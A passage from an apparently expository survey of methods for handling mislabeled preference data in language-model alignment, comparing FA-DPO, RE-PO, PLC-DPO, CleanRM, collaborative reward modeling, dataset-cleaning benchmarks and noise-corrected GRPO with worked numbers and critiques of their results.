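| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | -0.20 | -0.11 | -0.05 |

At a flip rate of 0.2, a label to which the policy assigns a 10% probability gets a weight of 0.21, compared with 1.23 under rDPO. If the flip rate is above 0.5, the weight becomes negative, and training pushes the policy toward the response that the rater rejected.

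After a warm-up that fits the flip-rate model, training alternates between that model and the policy. Two theorems support this procedure, but each assumes the other's conclusion. The first shows that if the flip rates are right, the policy learns the true preferences. The second shows that if the policy already predicts the true preferences, the flip-rate model converges quickly to the right values.

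Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, tie the error rate to the annotator instead. Annotator $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, the chance that a label from that person is correct. The method alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximization. It first computes the probability that each label is correct,

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)},$$

and then trains the policy on a mixture of the recorded label, with weight $w$, and its opposite, with weight $1-w$. Each annotator's new reliability is the average $w$ of that annotator's labels.

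RE-PO and FA-DPO make the same update when they use the same error rate. RE-PO's gradient weight on the DPO loss is $w-p$, and substituting $\varepsilon = 1-\eta_k$ turns this into FA-DPO's formula. If an annotator's reliability is above one half, $w$ is always larger than $p$, so training still moves toward the recorded label, only more gently. Cao and colleagues' claim that a label with a low $w$ reverses the direction of training is therefore wrong for these annotators.

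RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of test prompts, by up to 7.0 points with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The proof that it recovers the labelers' true reliabilities assumes a perfectly calibrated policy. RE-PO also needs records of who labeled each comparison, which preference datasets rarely include. Without such records, it can learn only one error rate for the whole dataset. In retests by Cho and colleagues, its win rate against DPO averaged 49.2%, so it did not improve on DPO.

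Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback, with and without added errors. In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the policy ranks correctly, and the win rate compares the policy with the model before preference training.

| Model and added flips | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, none | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
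| Pythia-1B, 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 40% | 62.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B was, surprisingly, as accurate with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%, probably because of how the team created the errors. They computed a flip score for every pair from the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, then flipped every label whose score exceeded 0.8. Although they made the estimator's task harder by giving it only the length features, nearly every label in some regions of the data was wrong and nearly every label elsewhere was right. An estimator that finds those regions can reverse the errors and lose almost nothing. Human errors are unlikely to follow such a clear pattern. If long responses raise the error rate from 20% to 30%, most labels on long responses are still correct, so reversing them would not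 help. Without added flips, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO, but its responses won no more often.

### Using the policy's own margin

PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) drops the features and uses the policy's own preference as evidence about each label. Let $m$ be the score gap in DPO's loss, which is positive when the policy favors the response labeled better. These gaps change in scale during training, so the method keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ and computes $z = (m-\mu)/s$. It then scores three possible states of the label:

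$$\ell_{\text{clean}} = \log \pi_{\text{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}}, \quad \ell_{\text{flip}} = \log \pi_{\text{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}}, \quad \ell_{\text{tie}} = \log \pi_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_{\text{tie}}}.$$

The $\pi$ terms are fixed starting weights, and the two $\tau$ values control how sharply the evidence separates the states. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives each state a share. The clean share trains the policy on the recorded label, the flipped share trains it on the reversed label, and the tied share shrinks the gap toward zero.

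For example, a pair with $m=-0.1$ has $z=-1$ when the running mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The policy gives the recorded label a probability of 47.5%. The main experiments use $\tau_{\text{dir}}=0.55$ and $\tau_{\text{tie}}=1.15$. Cho and colleagues don't list the starting weights, so this example uses equal ones.

| State | Score | Exponential | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | -1.82 | 0.16 | 2.4% |
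| Flipped | 1.82 | 6.16 | 91.4% |
| Tied | -0.87 | 0.42 | 6.2% |

A confidence gate then sets how much of this correction to apply. It rescales the largest share so that one third, the value when all three states are equally likely, becomes 0 and certainty becomes 1, then raises the result to the power 0.8. Here that gives 0.90, and multiplying by the maximum correction strength of 0.85 gives 0.76, so the final loss is 76% corrected loss and 24% ordinary DPO. DPO alone would raise the labeled winner with a gradient weight of 0.53. The combined loss has a weight of -0.17, so it lowers the labeled winner about a third as strongly. A larger starting weight for the clean state would weaken this reversal.

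During the first 7% of training, the correction is off and the method is plain DPO. This warm-up lets the policy learn something from the labels before the correction starts to override them based on the policy's own preferences.

Because $z$ is relative to the average gap, the method can treat a label as suspect even when the policy gives it a probability above 50%. If the running mean were 0.5 and $m$ were 0.1, $z$ would again be -1 and the shares would be the same, although the label's probability under the policy would be 52.5%. Gaps tend to grow during training, so this case is probably common. It may explain why the method assigned 26.5% of its total weight to the flipped state when the team had reversed only 5% of labels, though natural errors in the data could also contribute.

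### What PLC-DPO gains and where it loses

Cho and colleagues compared methods on four training datasets, covering 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO, and the next best method, rDPO, had 55.5%.

| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | 59.6% (ROPO) |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3% | 78.9% (rDPO) |
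| Nectar | 14 | 50.6% | 49.9% (RE-PO) |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2% | 49.2% (Dr. DPO) |

PLC-DPO's five-point lead comes more from consistency than from winning every combination. Some other method did better in 34 of the 57 combinations, but none of them did well on both UltraFeedback and HH-Golden. PLC-DPO scored below 50% in eight combinations, all with Qwen2.5-7B trained on Nectar or ORPO-mix, and its lowest score was 41.2%, on the benchmark MT-Bench. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, its average is indistinguishable from DPO's.

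PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO on UltraFeedback is also small compared with the variation between training runs. Over three random seeds, PLC-DPO averaged 59.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and ROPO 58.1%, but ROPO led by 55.8% to 54.8% on UltraFeedback's own test prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead of a reward model, PLC-DPO won 56.75% of the time on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and ROPO 56.5%. On 80 prompts from the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO led by 61.25% to 55%, a difference of only five prompts.

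Reversing labels appears to account for much of the improvement. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method averaged 59.0% on four test sets. The average fell to 51.6% without the flipped state and to 57.6% without the tied state. A version that only reduced the weight of doubtful labels averaged 53.4%.

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the original HH-RLHF data is the most relevant test for human errors. On that data, PLC-DPO averaged 56.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, ahead of ROPO at 53.1% and rDPO at 52.0%. But every method eventually made the policy worse, because the responses in that older dataset were poorer than what the model could already write. PLC-DPO only delayed the decline, since correcting which response is better can't help much when both are poor.

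### When a policy confirms its own mistakes

Letting the policy judge its own training labels creates a feedback loop. When PLC-DPO reverses a label, it pushes $m$ further down, which makes the label look more suspect the next time. If the policy has already learned a wrong label, the gap is large and positive, so the method classifies the label as clean and reinforces it. Only what the policy learns from other comparisons can break the loop.

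The team offers several diagnostics in reply. They flipped 20% of labels at random and measured how well the flipped share identifies the altered pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered pair gets a higher flipped share than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.731, and the average flipped share was 0.473 on altered pairs and 0.197 on the rest. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.734. If early mistakes had been reinforcing themselves, a later start should have helped more. The gate also keeps early corrections small, with the first fifth of training accounting for 1.9% of the total correction.

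On 8,000 unaltered test pairs, the flipped share predicted where an outside reward model disagreed with the dataset's label, with an AUROC of 0.779. The reward model wasn't used to train the policy, but it isn't independent of the evaluation because it also judged most of the win rates. The agreement shows that PLC-DPO tends to move labels toward the reward model's preferences, but it doesn't establish that those preferences are correct.

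The method did much worse in another test, where the same team concentrated the flips on what they call hard pairs. With 5% of labels flipped, the AUROC fell to 0.293, far worse than guessing. It rose to 0.368 at 10%, 0.493 at 20% and 0.592 at 30%. At the 5% level, the average flipped share was 0.074 for flipped pairs and 0.275 for untouched pairs. A low flipped share means a high $z$, so the policy favored the false labels more strongly than the original ones. Cho and colleagues caution that the untouched pairs also contain natural errors, which lower the AUROC, but natural errors alone would not make the deliberately reversed labels look cleaner than average.

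Random flips are easy for this kind of method to correct, because correct labels on similar pairs outnumber wrong ones and the policy learns the right pattern. The method can make the labels worse when most labels on a kind of comparison are wrong. Suppose again that raters prefer the response with a broken link 60% of the time. During the warm-up, the policy learns to favor links. The 40% of labels that are correct contradict the policy, so PLC-DPO is likely to reverse them, raising the error rate from 60% to nearly 100%. The safeguards don't prevent this, because they only ensure that the policy has learned the majority pattern before the method acts on it.

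### Calibrating with clean labels

Clean labels can break the loop because they don't depend on the policy's own estimates. *CleanRM* uses a small set of them to estimate flip rates for a reward model. It handles labels that mark a single response good or bad, such as user likes, but doesn't yet cover comparisons. Each prompt-response pair $x$ has a false negative rate $\mu(x)$ and a false positive rate $\nu(x)$.

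A neural network with two outputs predicts the two rates. The method then converts the recorded mark $r$, which is 0 or 1, into a corrected one:

$$\hat r^* = \frac{r-\hat\nu(x)}{1-\hat\mu(x)-\hat\nu(x)}.$$

With a false negative rate of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.3, the correction turns a recorded 1 into 1.17 and a recorded 0 into -0.5. Truly good responses get a 1 nine times out of ten, so their corrected marks average $0.9 \times 1.17 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1$. Truly bad ones get a 1 three times out of ten, so theirs average $0.3 \times 1.17 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0$.

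CleanRM trains the network by comparing the corrected marks with the clean ones using optimal transport, which matches two collections of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between a noisy example and a clean one is the difference between their marks plus the squared distance between their embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text. Without the distance term, the network could reproduce the overall proportion of good marks while matching answers about medicine to answers about cooking. Once the rates are fixed, the reward model trains on the unbiased loss from *Learning with Noisy Labels*, with a separate pair of rates for each example.

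This procedure does not fully match its justification. For any valid rates, the formula moves a recorded 1 to 1 or higher and a recorded 0 to 0 or lower, so it never brings a wrong mark closer to the truth. If the penalty for a mismatch is the squared difference between marks, then predicting no errors gives the lowest penalty for every matching. CleanRM changes this calculation by rescaling the penalties within each batch, so its estimates may depend on the rescaling. The proof that the method finds the true rates replaces each recorded mark with its probability, which avoids the problem. The proof also assumes that every neighborhood of similar responses contains both truly good and truly bad ones.

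The method nevertheless did well in experiments. The team took three datasets, treated their marks as true, set aside 5% as clean, and flipped some of the rest with probabilities that depended on a reward model's predictions. Based on Pan and colleagues' counts for the same datasets, 5% would be about 1,400 responses for HelpSteer, 4,900 for UltraFeedback and 5,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows $R^2$ on unaltered test data. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every response. TrainRef is the strongest competing method that also uses clean labels.

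| Dataset | No correction | SelectiveRM | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | -0.187 | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

SelectiveRM, the optimal-transport reward model of Pan and colleagues, uses no clean labels. It matches recorded marks to the reward model's own predictions for similar responses, but only for a fixed fraction of the data. It leaves the worst-matching examples out of the update, so a mark that contradicts the predictions for similar responses has no effect. This method removes suspect data instead of estimating flip rates, but someone still has to guess the overall error rate, because the best fraction to keep is roughly one minus that rate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern, as the broken links do. In these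 tests, having thousands of clean labels improved $R^2$ by only 0.03 to 0.06 over SelectiveRM.

Estimating a separate rate for each example contributed more. When *CleanRM* used a single rate for the whole dataset and kept the unbiased loss, $R^2$ fell to 0.100 on HelpSteer, 0.423 on UltraFeedback and 0.689 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The method also helped larger reward models. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbone on PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised $R^2$ from 0.673 to 0.808, although TrainRef reached 0.791. The paper lacks a useful comparison with a reward model trained on the clean labels alone. All the models in the main table start from an existing reward model, which a few thousand reliable labels might improve substantially on their own.

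The team also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two policies with GRPO. They then tested the policies on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and had another language model judge what share of the responses were safe.

| Policy | Benchmark | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 66.5% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
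| Qwen3-8B | FFT | 28.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | DAN | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 52.2% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FFT | 39.9% | 55.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DAN | 46.3% | 54.0% | 57.5% |

These are large improvements, and they show that a better reward model can produce a better policy. SelectiveRM's own paper reports much smaller ones, such as a rise from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench with Qwen2.5-7B. Both evaluations count a refusal as safe and neither measures helpfulness, so a policy that refused everything would score 100%. CleanRM's policies also trained for only 20 updates, partly to avoid over-optimizing the reward, so they had little time to learn to exploit its remaining errors.

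### Minority preferences as errors

All of these methods can treat a difference in taste as an error. Cao and colleagues state the underlying assumption that each pair has one noise-free preference and any label that departs from it is an error. *CleanRM* illustrates noise with two replies to a user, one offering practical help and the other empathy. It treats the practical reply as truly better and calls the feedback noisy when annotators who value emotional support choose the empathetic one, even though they may have accurately reported what they wanted.

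If a population really splits 60 to 40, plain DPO trains the model toward a 60% preference. A method that wrongly estimates a 30% flip rate trains it toward 75%, and one that wrongly estimates 40% trains it toward 100%. These methods count real minority preferences as labeling errors, so the model favors the majority's choice more strongly than the population does.

PLC-DPO's tied state barely responds to disagreement between annotators, though in principle it could protect the pairs they disagree on. Cho and colleagues applied a trained policy to 10,461 comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair. The average tied share was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed, and 0.100 when most of them chose a tie. These differences are statistically clear but too small to change training much.

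Clean labels don't remove the problem either, because somebody has to decide whose judgment counts as clean. If the auditors prefer practical help, the estimator will learn that votes for empathy are usually errors. Recording who gave each label can make the problem worse. RE-PO gives a low reliability to an annotator who consistently disagrees with the majority. Once that reliability falls below one half, each of the annotator's labels trains the policy toward the response they rejected.

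## Finding mislabeled comparisons and removing or relabeling them

The methods described so far adjust the training loss. Developers can also clean the dataset before training by finding comparisons whose labels look wrong and removing or relabeling them. The cleaned data works with any training method, and people can read the flagged comparisons.

Even a perfect reward model could not find every error from one label per comparison. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the limit for an analyst who knows the true score gap $d$ and considers a reversed label as likely as an intact one. The analyst's best guess about whether an error reversed the label is wrong with probability

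$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 12% for a gap of 2. The difficulty is that, under the Bradley–Terry model, raters sometimes pick the lower-scoring response anyway. If errors reverse 20% of labels at random, they account for only 40% of the labels that contradict a 1-point gap, but 83% of those that contradict a 3-point gap. A filter is therefore most reliable when the contradiction is large.

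### Score gaps from models trained on the same data

The score-gap method behind the 25% estimate for HH-RLHF comes from *Secrets of RLHF Part II*. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models that differed only in the order of the data, then averaged the ten score gaps for each comparison. The average gap was -5.86 for a comparison in which the rater preferred "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice on studying for a test. It was 0.0027 for a comparison between two nearly identical questions about a running routine, and 9.16 for one in which the rater preferred a refusal to reveal a singer's home address over a reply that gave one.

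A reward model can contradict labels it was trained on because, during a first pass through the data, it mostly learns patterns that many labels support, and a stray label has little influence. It stops doing so if it trains long enough to memorize individual labels. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, the peer-reviewed version of their work, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary reward model's accuracy on held-out data peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell. One pass takes about 4,800 steps at their batch size, so the peak came near the end of the first pass.

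The team then sorted the comparisons by average gap, divided them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on held-out comparisons. When the team flipped the labels in those two tenths, models trained on the flipped labels did about as well as models trained on normal data. Models trained on the next two tenths learned almost nothing.

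This result is weaker evidence of labeling errors than it appears. The method selects comparisons whose labels contradict the general pattern, so a model trained only on them will learn the opposite pattern, and flipping the labels will restore the general one. The same thing would happen if every label were honest and the selected ones came from people with minority preferences.

GPT-4's labels are a better check because they don't depend on the ten models. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels only 16.4% of the time, but that figure covers just the 500 comparisons with the lowest gaps, or the bottom 3% of the held-out set. Where the gap was near zero, it agreed 54.4% of the time. If agreement rises steadily across the quarter of the data with negative gaps, GPT-4 would disagree with roughly 65% of the human labels in that quarter.

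### Committees and language-model judges

Reward models trained on a dataset learn its consistent mistakes. If raters tend to favor responses with broken links, all ten models will too. Outside judges can avoid this problem, though they have their own biases.

Yeh and Li (*Clean First, Align Later*, 2025) tested a committee of six public reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. They tested two rules, one that flags a comparison when all six models vote against the label and one that flags it when more than half do. Scoring the 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic's data took under six hours on four H200 processors. The score-gap method took up to 16 hours because it has to train its own models.

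A committee of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If six judges each erred independently on 20% of comparisons, at least four would be wrong together only 1.7% of the time. If they all erred on the same comparisons, that figure would be 20%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight language models matched human preferences less well than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on such preferences.

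Unanimity among models may still be a useful sign that a label is correct. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, had people check 50 comparisons on which three language models had agreed and 50 on which they had split. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the models' label in 77.4% of the unanimous cases and 57.9% of the split ones. These percentages appear to be 24 of 31 and 11 of 19 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

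A single language model can also find mislabeled comparisons. Yeh and Li asked GPT-4o to rate both responses from 1 to 10 and flagged the comparison if the rejected response scored higher. This cost about $350 for Anthropic's data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses more elaborate prompts, which include the human raters' guidelines and up to eight labeled examples.

### Two reward models that select data for each other

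*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) presents Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which trains two reward models side by side and filters the data during training. Each model discards the 20 or 30% of each batch on which its own loss is highest, and the other model trains on the rest. This exchange is meant to prevent the feedback loop in which a model keeps the labels that agree with its own mistakes. Before each pass through the data, CRM also sorts the comparisons from easy to hard so that the two models learn at a similar pace.

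The team trained 3-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped at random and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons from other sources.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 64.4% |
| One model, filtering its own data | 67.6% |
| Easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 71.5% |
| Two models filtering for each other, no ordering | 72.3% |
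| Full CRM | 74.4% |

Models that filter data for each other do better than models that filter their own, but sorting the data without discarding any adds seven points, most of the ten-point gain. On HH-RLHF's own test set, CRM beat the ordinary model by only 61.1% to 60.0%. The paper also reports an 11-point gain with no added label flips, but this result is less certain because the ordinary model's scores in that test are identical, in every category, to its scores after training on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped. One set is probably a copying error.

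CRM's advantage in detection is modest. On another dataset with 40% of labels flipped, 83% of the comparisons with the highest loss under CRM were flipped, compared with 78% under an ordinary reward model. CRM takes about 2.6 times as much computation as training one model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra computation is worthwhile because two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models reached 77.2% on RewardBench, while a single 7-billion-parameter one reached 73.0%. But they tested only random flips, and both CRM models learn from the same labels, so neither can correct a mistake that most raters make.

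### What to do with a suspect comparison

The simplest treatments are to remove the comparison or flip its label. Wang and colleagues also tried softer ones. Label smoothing applies cDPO's loss, with $\alpha$ in place of $\varepsilon$, to selected comparisons only. An adaptive margin subtracts the average gap $\hat\mu$ from the new model's score gap before computing the loss, so the model must separate clear pairs by more than doubtful ones. (The printed formula puts $\hat\mu$ outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect, but the results suggest that the code did not.)

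The treatments differ in how much they weight the gradient that raises the recorded winner's score. In this table, $p$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded label, $z$ is that model's score gap, and the ten older models gave the comparison an average gap of -2.

| Treatment | Gradient weight | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | $1-p$ | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Remove | 0 | 0 | 0 |
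| Flip | $-p$ | -0.50 | -0.10 |
| Smooth, $\alpha=0.2$ | $1-p-\alpha$ | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Margin | $1-\sigma(z-\hat\mu)$ | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Soft label from the gap | $\sigma(\hat\mu)-p$ | -0.38 | 0.02 |

The last treatment sets the target probability to $\sigma(\hat\mu)$. Swapping the recorded label changes the sign of $\hat\mu$ but leaves the target for each response the same, so the label no longer matters. The new reward model learns to match the average of the ten older ones.

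Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, moves between these treatments during training. It gives each label a weight of 1 if the policy agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly. As the contradiction grows, the weight falls to 0. At one half, the comparison has no effect, and at 0, the label is fully reversed. Unlike PLC-DPO, RW-DPO never treats a label the policy favors as suspect. In the team's tests, its win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

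Whether to flip or remove depends on how often the filter is right. Suppose that it flags 20% of comparisons and that all the other labels are correct. Removal leaves 80% of the data. Flipping keeps all of it, but if a share $q$ of the flagged labels were really wrong, flipping leaves an error rate of $0.2(1-q)$. By the rule that a label with flip rate $\varepsilon$ is worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a clean one, flipping is better when

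$$\big(1-0.4(1-q)\big)^2 > 0.8,$$

or when $q$ is above about 74%. Below 50%, flipping is worse than leaving the labels alone. The labels that Wang and colleagues' models contradicted most strongly clear the 74% threshold, but the full quarter with negative gaps probably does not.

Their reinforcement learning results are consistent with this. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each one with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. The table shows wins and losses on 100 prompts; the remaining comparisons were ties.

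| Treatment | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the most suspect labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |
| Soft label from the gap | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |

Flipping greatly improved harmlessness but not helpfulness. It also helped less with summaries, where only about 15% of comparisons had a negative gap. The team had found that flipping the 20% of comparisons with the lowest gaps helped when they trained a model on that portion alone, but with the full dataset they flipped only the lowest 10%. They did not test removal.

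### Thirteen methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, is the broadest test of these methods. It covers the judge, the score gap and both committee rules, each with removal and flipping, plus five methods based on text statistics. Two of these five ignore the labels and keep only 6,000 prompts. One picks prompts with many topic tags, and the other picks prompts that add new tags. The remaining three use instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response. One removes comparisons according to the preferred response's IFD. The other two select the comparisons with the smallest difference in IFD between the two responses, and one removes them while the other flips their labels.

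For each cleaned dataset, the team fine-tuned Llama3-8B to imitate the preferred responses and then trained it with DPO. A separate reward model scored the answers. The table shows the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
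| Judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Score gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Score gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most topic tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
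| Most varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| IFD, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| IFD difference, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| IFD difference, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Majority vote with removal was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Its gain was large on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF and small on the other two. Overall, cleaning lowered the score in 30 of the 52 cases. Removal beat flipping in 16 of 20 direct comparisons, and flipping improved on the uncleaned data in only three.

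The small gain on UltraFeedback is unsurprising because GPT-4 produced that dataset's labels, so a committee vote against a label is a disagreement between models. Such disagreement is common; Cho and colleagues found that an outside reward model contradicted 22.9% of UltraFeedback's labels.

Majority vote with removal also raised scores in most cases across different models and training algorithms. When five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained with DPO, the score rose for all five on both Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. With Llama3-8B and eight preference-optimization algorithms, it rose in 30 of 32 cases. The exceptions were CPO on HelpSteer2, where it dropped from 6.92 to 4.31, and KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 3.83 to 3.37. One of the eight algorithms, rDPO, scored below plain DPO on every dataset when both were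 trained on uncleaned data.

### Why flipping helped in one study and hurt in the other

Wang and colleagues found that flipping labels with low score gaps made a policy much less harmful. But when Yeh and Li flipped labels chosen in nearly the same way from the same dataset, the score fell from 6.00 to 5.25.

Yeh and Li's explanation is that many flagged comparisons have problems that a new label can't fix. They read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept ones tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses to these prompts were generic or made up, so neither response in a pair was worth imitating. Some flagged labels were also correct, so flipping them added errors.

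An earlier reading of Anthropic's data supports the same conclusion. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified six reasons for unreliable labels, only one of which was a plain mistake. The others were subjective questions with too little context, raters using different criteria, raters applying different thresholds for the same criterion, pairs in which both responses were harmful, and pairs in which both were wrong or irrelevant. When both responses were bad, raters still had to choose one because the form had no option for rejecting both.

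Results from methods that ignore labels also support this explanation. On Anthropic-HH, keeping only 6,000 prompts with many or varied tags gave more than half of the committee's improvement, although it discarded over 95% of the data and corrected no labels.

Poor prompts can't fully explain the conflict, because the inspection covered HelpSteer2 and the studies directly conflict on Anthropic's data. On Anthropic's data, flipping the labels chosen by the committee did work, raising the score to 6.84 or 7.01, so the result depends heavily on which labels are flipped. The two studies also used the labels differently. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a flipped label affected only the reward model, but Yeh and Li's policies first learned to imitate the preferred responses. If both responses are bad, flipping the label makes the policy imitate the other bad response, whereas removing the comparison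 keeps it from imitating either.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Yeh and Li's second measure, the win-tie rate, makes cleaning look better than it is. It is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o rates the answer from the cleaned-data model at least as high as the other model's. Because ties count as successes, a cleaned-data model that is only as good as the other scores above 0.5. If 30% of prompts were ties, it would score 0.65, and many methods scored about that. The paper doesn't report how often ties occurred. In 24 of the 30 cases where cleaning lowered the average reward, the win-tie rate was still above 0.5, and it was 0.705 for the CPO model whose reward dropped by 2.6 points. Each rate also comes from only 200 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 0.07 either way.

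The average reward avoids the problem with ties, but it depends on which reward model does the scoring. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two others. Majority vote with removal still improved the results on three datasets, but on UltraFeedback one of the new scorers rated the uncleaned model above all 13 alternatives. The scorers also aren't fully independent of the cleaning. The main scorer was not on the committee, but the one that rated the uncleaned UltraFeedback model highest belongs to the same family as a committee member. If the committee and the scorers both favor a certain style, removing comparisons that go against it will raise the score even if the labels were correct. The judge-based methods have the same problem with the win-tie rate, since GPT-4o both cleaned the data and judged the results. A human check on 50 Anthropic-HH prompts showed high agreement with GPT-4o, but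 it covered only one method and one dataset.

For the score-gap and IFD methods, Yeh and Li tried removing or flipping 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the data and reported the best result. Even if the rate makes no difference, choosing the best of four runs inflates the score by about one standard deviation of the random variation between runs. Removal by score gap on Anthropic-HH scored 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06 as the rate increased, which looks more like random variation than a trend. On UltraFeedback, all four rates lowered the score. The majority vote had no rate to tune, so its lead over these methods is more credible than their lead over leaving the data uncleaned.

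One result is hard to explain by label quality. The majority rule flags every comparison that the unanimous rule flags, plus others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the unanimous set cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing the larger majority set raised it to 8.48. The tables don't include repeated runs, so this could be chance. The benchmark also never removes an equal number of comparisons at random, so some of the effect could come from training on less data.

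Yeh and Li could not measure how many errors each method caught or how many good labels it discarded, because none of the four datasets has labels known to be correct. They propose building a benchmark with some human-verified labels. They also warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. A higher reward score would not reveal this loss, since the scoring model may also be biased toward the majority's view.

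## Correcting rewards during reinforcement learning

Cleaning a dataset doesn't correct the errors that a reward model or verifier later makes when scoring the policy's new responses. Of the methods for correcting these errors, noise-corrected GRPO has the most complete mathematical treatment. It applies the unbiased loss from *Learning with Noisy Labels* to rewards instead of labels.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

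El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, treat every response as either right or wrong and assume that the reward model mislabels it with a fixed probability. To measure the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems with their correct answers and corrupted half of the answers by changing numbers or adding bugs. The false positive rate $f_+$ is the share of corrupted answers the reward model accepted, and the false negative rate $f_-$ is the share of intact answers it rejected. Their reward models output continuous scores, so they counted a positive score as 1 (accepted) and a negative score as 0 (rejected).

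During training, the method replaces each recorded reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f_+}{1-f_+-f_-}.$$

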